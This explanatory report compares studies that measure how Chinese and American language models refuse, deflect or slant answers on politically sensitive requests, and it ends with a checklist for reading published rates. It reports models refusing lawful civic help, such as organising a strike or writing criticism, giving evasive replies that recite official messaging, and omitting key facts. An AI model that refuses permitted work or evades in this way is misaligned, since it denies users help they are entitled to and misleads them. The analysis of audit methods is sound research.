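Comparing Chinese with American models mixes the effects of law, training text, engineering and company policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoid much of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 216 political requests in which an ordinary citizen asks for help with something peaceful and lawful. In one, the citizen asks for help organising a strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan over the minimum wage. Matched versions set the strike in Lyon and Marseille, or in the fictional Riverton and Oakvale, and otherwise change only the name of the government.

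The requests cover 18 topics. Half involve organising other people, and half involve researching and writing alone. Half support the government's policy, and half oppose it. Liu and colleagues first sent them in English to four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open-weight models.

| Models | Refused when set in China (%) | Refused when set abroad (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubao | 98.6 | 61.1 |
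| DeepSeek | 90.3 | 11.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8 | 12.5 |
| All four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8 | 22.2 |

The Chinese models refused 28.5 percent of the requests set in fictional places, close to the rate for real foreign ones, so naming a city doesn't trigger the refusals. Kimi offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. Two AI reviewers scored the replies. When people scored a sample of 480, the gap was almost as large, at 77.3 percent against 21.6 percent.

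A 62-point gap is far too large to be explained by general caution or weak engineering, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the law. Organising a protest is more dangerous in Beijing than in Washington, so a model might refuse to help in order to protect the user. Six of the 18 topics are also about elections, and a request about the Chinese government's campaign-finance rules makes little sense in a country without competitive national elections.

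The American models give some idea of how much this matters, because they refused 22.9 percent of the requests set in China although no Chinese law required it. For *An Export We Don’t Want*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten models, most of them American. They refused 34 percent of requests for material criticising authorities in countries with restrictive speech laws, against 14 percent elsewhere. Osmonbekov reports that one refusal, from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, included a warning that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. If similar caution accounts for about 23 points of the Chinese models' gap, roughly 39 points remain for Chinese law, training data and company policy to explain.

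CEIAS found that Communist Party messaging depended more on the topic than on the country. Kimi switched to it in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding, because they counted refusals to help, while CEIAS looked for official messaging inside answers. A model could help organise a strike in Lyon and still repeat Beijing's positions when asked about human rights in France.

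### Organising, criticism and the country of the developer

Like Chinese social media censors, the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested were stricter about organising than about criticism. They refused 59.7 percent of requests to organise people and 32.6 percent of requests to write alone. Even for activities that supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 23.6 to 53.7 percent when they involved organising others. Opposing the government raised refusals by a smaller 15 points.

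Companies differed widely around this average. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao and 42 for Qwen, while DeepSeek refused slightly less often. Organising harmless events, such as a charity book drive, also raised refusals somewhat. Political organising raised them by 18.8 points more than harmless organising did, but this extra effect is statistically uncertain because the study covered only four models (p = 0.26 in the test that allows for the small number).

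The models were stricter than the social-media censors in one respect, refusing 41.7 percent of requests to criticise the government even when nobody else was involved. They can usually tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models in Chinese to classify the requests, three correctly labelled solo criticism 95.2 percent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests about organising in China. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may restrict more than they need to because the law punishes them for restricting too little, but can't rule out the influence of training data or general safety training.

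Their broader comparison by country of developer was inconclusive. It used 58 requests to help an authoritarian government, for instance by rigging an election or censoring the press, and 58 harmful requests with no political content. The Chinese models refused more of both than the American models did, and the gap was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But randomly shuffling the labels "Chinese" and "American" among the eight models gives a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.243), and the difference disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini. These results don't contradict Pan and Xu, who asked for information about censored subjects, because refusing to help rig an election isn't censorship in the usual sense.

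### Fewer refusals can hide more evasion

Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. Organising still raised refusals by about the same amount, but the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad fell by about 42 points, to roughly 18. Deflections, which gave some help but hedged it heavily, rose from 2 percent of answers in English to 23 percent in Chinese. Replies that only sent the user to official channels counted as refusals, not deflections.

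This complicates Pan and Xu's finding that models refuse more in Chinese. Counting only refusals would miss much of the evasion in the Chinese replies and could make a model look more open in Chinese than it is. When Liu and colleagues counted deflections as failures to help, the gap in Chinese widened to about 32 points. That recovers only about a third of the fall in the gap, so the models still seem to distinguish less sharply between China and other countries when the request is in Chinese.

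The gap may be smaller in Chinese because the models refused fewer requests about China, or because they refused more requests about other countries. The second explanation would fit Pan and Xu's result. Liu and colleagues report the size of the gap in Chinese but not the two refusal rates behind it, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The Chinese scores are also preliminary, since nobody has yet settled the cases on which the two AI reviewers disagreed.

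*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine Chinese and non-Chinese models that handle both images and text. The overall refusal rate was slightly lower with Chinese prompts than with English ones, but all nine models adopted the Chinese state's framing more often in Chinese, by between 3.2 and 26.3 percentage points.

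## Choosing questions, access and scoring: why audits report different rates

DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the questions in Pan and Xu's audit, but in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara report that it gave no answer on only 1.9 percent of their topics. Both teams used an API and asked in Chinese about subjects that China censors, so prompt language can't explain the gap. Qiu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, while Pan and Xu don't name a version, so the models may have differed. But most of the gap probably comes from which questions each team asked and how it scored the responses.

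### What the 1.9 percent leaves out

In February and March 2025, Qiu and colleagues asked R1 to comment on 646 topics, each introduced as a "social issue in China". Twelve got no answer. The API returned an error for four and a blank reply for the other eight. The 1.9 percent rate counts only these twelve topics and excludes polite apologies, which count as replies.

A second measure is meant to detect replies that avoid the topic. The researchers counted the topic's words in R1's written reasoning and in its answer. The relevance score is the answer's count divided by the reasoning's count, times 100. For example, suppose the topic is "Wuhan hospital protest" (an invented one). If the reasoning contains all three words and the answer contains only "Wuhan", the score is 1 ÷ 3 × 100, or 33. If the answer is only about social harmony, the score is 0.

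Seventy-two topics scored 0. The article reports this as 11.1 percent of the topics that got a reply, but it is 11.1 percent of all 646 topics and 11.4 percent of the 634 that got a reply. With the twelve unanswered topics, the total is 84, or 13 percent, which is nearly seven times the headline figure but far below 36 percent.

The score is easy to compute but crude. "Sorry, I cannot answer that question" contains no topic words, so it gets 0, the same as an answer about another subject. An official slogan that repeats the topic's words can get 100. As a control, the researchers used 20 harmless topics, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage, and none scored 0. That is weak evidence because the sample is small. If R1's true rate of zero scores on harmless topics were also 11 percent, there would still be about a one in ten chance that none of the 20 scored 0. The scores as a whole are better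 evidence of a difference, since they were significantly higher for the harmless topics.

The researchers also tried to identify the words that R1 had suppressed. They gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. For 52 of the 286 topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's. This may be because V3 was reviewing the reasoning it was given, not because R1 censored the word. The most common missing words also include "review", "dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which people use when commenting on a draft.

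### How the list of questions sets the rate

Qiu and colleagues took their topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives material censored in China. A topic qualified if the authorities had suppressed even one article about it, so broad subjects could make the list. The list has 103 topics on Covid-19 and public health and 87 on culture, education and society. R1 showed no censorship on the 22 technology topics or the 15 on rural and environmental issues. By contrast, about half of Pan and Xu's questions come from individual Wikipedia pages that the government blocked, so the government had censored the subject itself. A request to comment on a social issue is also easier to answer with generalities than a request for information about Gao Yu.

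Qiu and colleagues noticed that *R1dacted* found much more censorship with a similar list of topics. They suggest this is because it tested smaller models trained on R1's output, which might be more strictly moderated than R1 itself. The counting rules could also explain the difference. *R1dacted* counted answers that repeated Beijing's position as censorship, but such an answer about Taiwan would normally mention Taiwan and so pass the relevance test.

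With a much broader list, censorship of Chinese subjects can have little effect on the average refusal rate. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures from around the world, in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supports. Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3 percent were refusals. Only 57 of the figures were born in China, so a model that refused to discuss any of them but answered about everyone else would have an overall refusal rate of 2.4 percent.

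The breakdown by birthplace is more informative. DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about Chinese figures more often than questions about people from other regions. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information. The language results also differ from Pan and Xu's, because DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese. Averaging the refusal rate over six languages would hide that as well.

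### When is a missing fact an omission?

Noels and colleagues identified omissions by comparing each model's answers with those of the other models. They used another model to record whether each answer accused the person it described of a crime such as corruption or genocide, or credited them with opposing one. They did the same for human rights and the UN's development goals. If at least 80 percent of the models that gave a valid description made the same point, they counted its absence from any other model's answer as an omission. GPT-4o, for instance, left out an accusation that met this threshold for 9 percent of 310 figures born in a group of developed countries.

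Models can agree on something false. Most of the panel is Western, and Noels and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate the omissions of non-Western models. For accusations of crimes, the models reached 80 percent agreement on only nine of the 57 Chinese figures, so a single figure can move a model's rate by 11 percentage points. The length of answers also affects omission rates. Wenxiaoyan's answers averaged about 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 2,880 for DeepSeek's. Claude's answers were as short as Wenxiaoyan's, and Claude also had a high omission rate.

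The threshold also errs in the opposite direction, because it cannot catch an omission shared by all three Chinese models in the panel of 14. If all three leave out an accusation that the other eleven make, only 79 percent of the panel has made it. That is just short of the threshold, so none of the three is marked down. The rule can still catch a single Chinese model that differs from the rest.

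### The same model through different routes

Pan and Xu's API tests would miss cases where DeepSeek's app deletes an answer after the model has written it. In the March 2025 tests by Ablove and colleagues, 62 percent of the blocks in DeepSeek's app came after the answer had started to appear. On average, these interrupted answers were almost as long as complete ones.

This was still happening in November 2026, when AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) asked nine models about feminism in China. Twice, text appeared on the screen and then vanished. In one case, DeepSeek was asked in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. It had found 29 search results and begun summarising reports about closed accounts when the text vanished.

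Web search can also change the rate. DeepSeek's app answered 88 percent of the time when it skipped the search and 22 percent of the time when it completed one, excluding questions that the filter stopped at once. Search results may bring in material that sets off the filter, or the app may search mainly when a question is sensitive. Either way, an API test without web search could miss many of these blocks.

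Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's app blocked 30 of 80 questions in Simplified Chinese, or 38 percent. This is close to Pan and Xu's 36 percent only by coincidence, because it leaves out refusals by the model itself and includes any question that the app blocked at least once in five attempts. Across all three language versions, the app blocked 88 of 240 questions at least once (37 percent), but only 230 of 1,200 attempts (19 percent). An article could correctly quote either rate as DeepSeek's blocking rate.

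Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and its answers may vary by host. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and a group of mostly Western models 100 questions on China-sensitive topics. R1's answers differed significantly from the others, but those from a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. This is hard to reconcile with *R1dacted*, which found censorship in R1 even without DeepSeek's service. Whatever the reason for the discrepancy, a result for DeepSeek-R1 is incomplete without the name of the host.

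### One evasive reply, scored six ways

Suppose a tester asks about Gao Yu in Chinese and gets a 150-character reply. The reply names her once, states that China is governed by law and that the courts protect everyone's rights, and recommends official sources. It doesn't mention that she is a journalist or that the authorities arrested her. It contains none of Pan and Xu's refusal keywords.

| Scoring rule | Result for this reply |
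| --- | --- |
| Pan and Xu: refusal | Not a refusal |
| Pan and Xu: accuracy | Completely inaccurate, because the key facts are missing |
| Qiu and colleagues: no answer | Answered |
| Qiu and colleagues: relevance | 100, if the topic is her name and the reasoning also names her |
| Noels and colleagues: refusal | Depends on the scoring model |
| Ablove and colleagues: blocking | Not blocked, unless the app removes it |

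If a model gave a reply like this to every question, Pan and Xu would report a refusal rate of 0 percent and a complete-inaccuracy rate of 100 percent. Under the relevance rule, replacing "Gao Yu" with "this person" would lower the reply's score from 100 to 0.

Noels and colleagues' scoring model compares each reply with a Wikipedia summary and classifies it as broadly describing the same person, not describing the same person, or refusing to answer. Its instructions class a reply that "simply points to a reference" as a refusal, which might cover the advice to consult official sources. If the model instead classifies the reply as describing Gao Yu, the reply goes on to the omission test. If it finds no match, the researchers discard the reply as unreliable. Liu and colleagues counted replies that only sent the user to official channels as refusals, so they would probably count this one too.

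### Tests of the newest models

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) argues that refusal is not the main sign of a pro-China lean. Ozerov tested models for Vals AI, a benchmarking company, using hundreds of political questions about China in several languages. DeepSeek's latest model refused often. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. There were exceptions. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited the United Nations among its sources.

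The setting also changed the answers. Telling models that a US company was using them generally made their answers less favourable to China. Running Chinese models inside coding-agent software generally had the same effect and typically reduced refusals. Requiring a yes or no answer sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models then reasoned more often about what answer the tester expected.

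Ozerov scores answers from −1, the least pro-China, to +1, the most, and lets readers choose how to treat refusals. That choice can determine whether a model appears critical of China or favourable to it. A model that refuses 60 percent of questions and scores −1 on the rest would average −0.4 if refusals count as 0, and +0.2 if they count as +1. If refusals are left out, it would average −1, the most critical score possible.

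In Aleph Alpha's September 2026 test, none of the six Chinese models gave balanced answers more than 41 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small. Jarvis AI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. A low score can reflect either refusals or official slogans, because the test counts both as unbalanced.

Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in these results. It sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign models. It presented its own language model, Kolibri, days after publishing the test, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). Jarvis AI notes that the company published its method and sample answers, so outsiders can at least check its judgements.

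*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts instead of answering questions. The July 2026 test mainly measures whether models will help spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources, so a refusal normally improves a model's score. Because a model might also refuse for political reasons, the study included a control with factually grounded claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96 percent of harmless political claims but only 18 percent of the China-critical ones. Kimi K3's rate fell by 64 percentage points. Among the Chinese models, only GLM 5.2 did not follow this pattern.

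Because the control compares each model with itself, general reluctance to write about politics can't explain these drops. But a model that won't write a critical post might still answer a factual question about the same event. Access mattered here too, because the API run by Moonshot, Kimi's developer, blocked 55 of 200 prompts. Quelle and colleagues work for pattrn.ai, which runs a service that monitors information operations, so they have an interest in showing the problem is serious.

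One of the newest figures uses Pan and Xu's list. Interpretic AI put the questions in Chinese to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and had another language model judge the replies. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that 98 of 113 replies to sensitive questions, or 86.7 percent, were judged censored. Interpretic publishes a modified version of the model that it advertises as uncensored, so a high figure for the original helps it promote that version. Interpretic doesn't name the judging model or say whether people checked a sample of the judgments, and no outside group had repeated the test by 1 November.

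The 86.7 percent can't be compared with Pan and Xu's 36 percent for DeepSeek, even though both come from the same list of questions. It is for a different model, uses a broader definition of censorship, and excludes the less sensitive questions. If none of the other 32 replies were censored, the rate for the full list would be 98 out of 145, or 68 percent. The split between sensitive and less sensitive questions also differs, since removing the 30 that Pan and Xu class as less sensitive leaves 115, not 113.

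### A checklist for reading a published rate

- Find out what the percentage is a percentage of: all replies, only the answers, or questions blocked at least once.
- Look at how the researchers chose the questions, and how the same model did on harmless ones.
- Check the exact model version, the test date and the prompt language.
- Check whether the test used an app, the developer's API or another host, and whether web search was on.
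- Work out how the scoring rule would treat a slogan, an admission of ignorance and a false answer.
- See whether people checked a sample of the scores, and how often they disagreed.
- Find out what the organisation behind the test sells.
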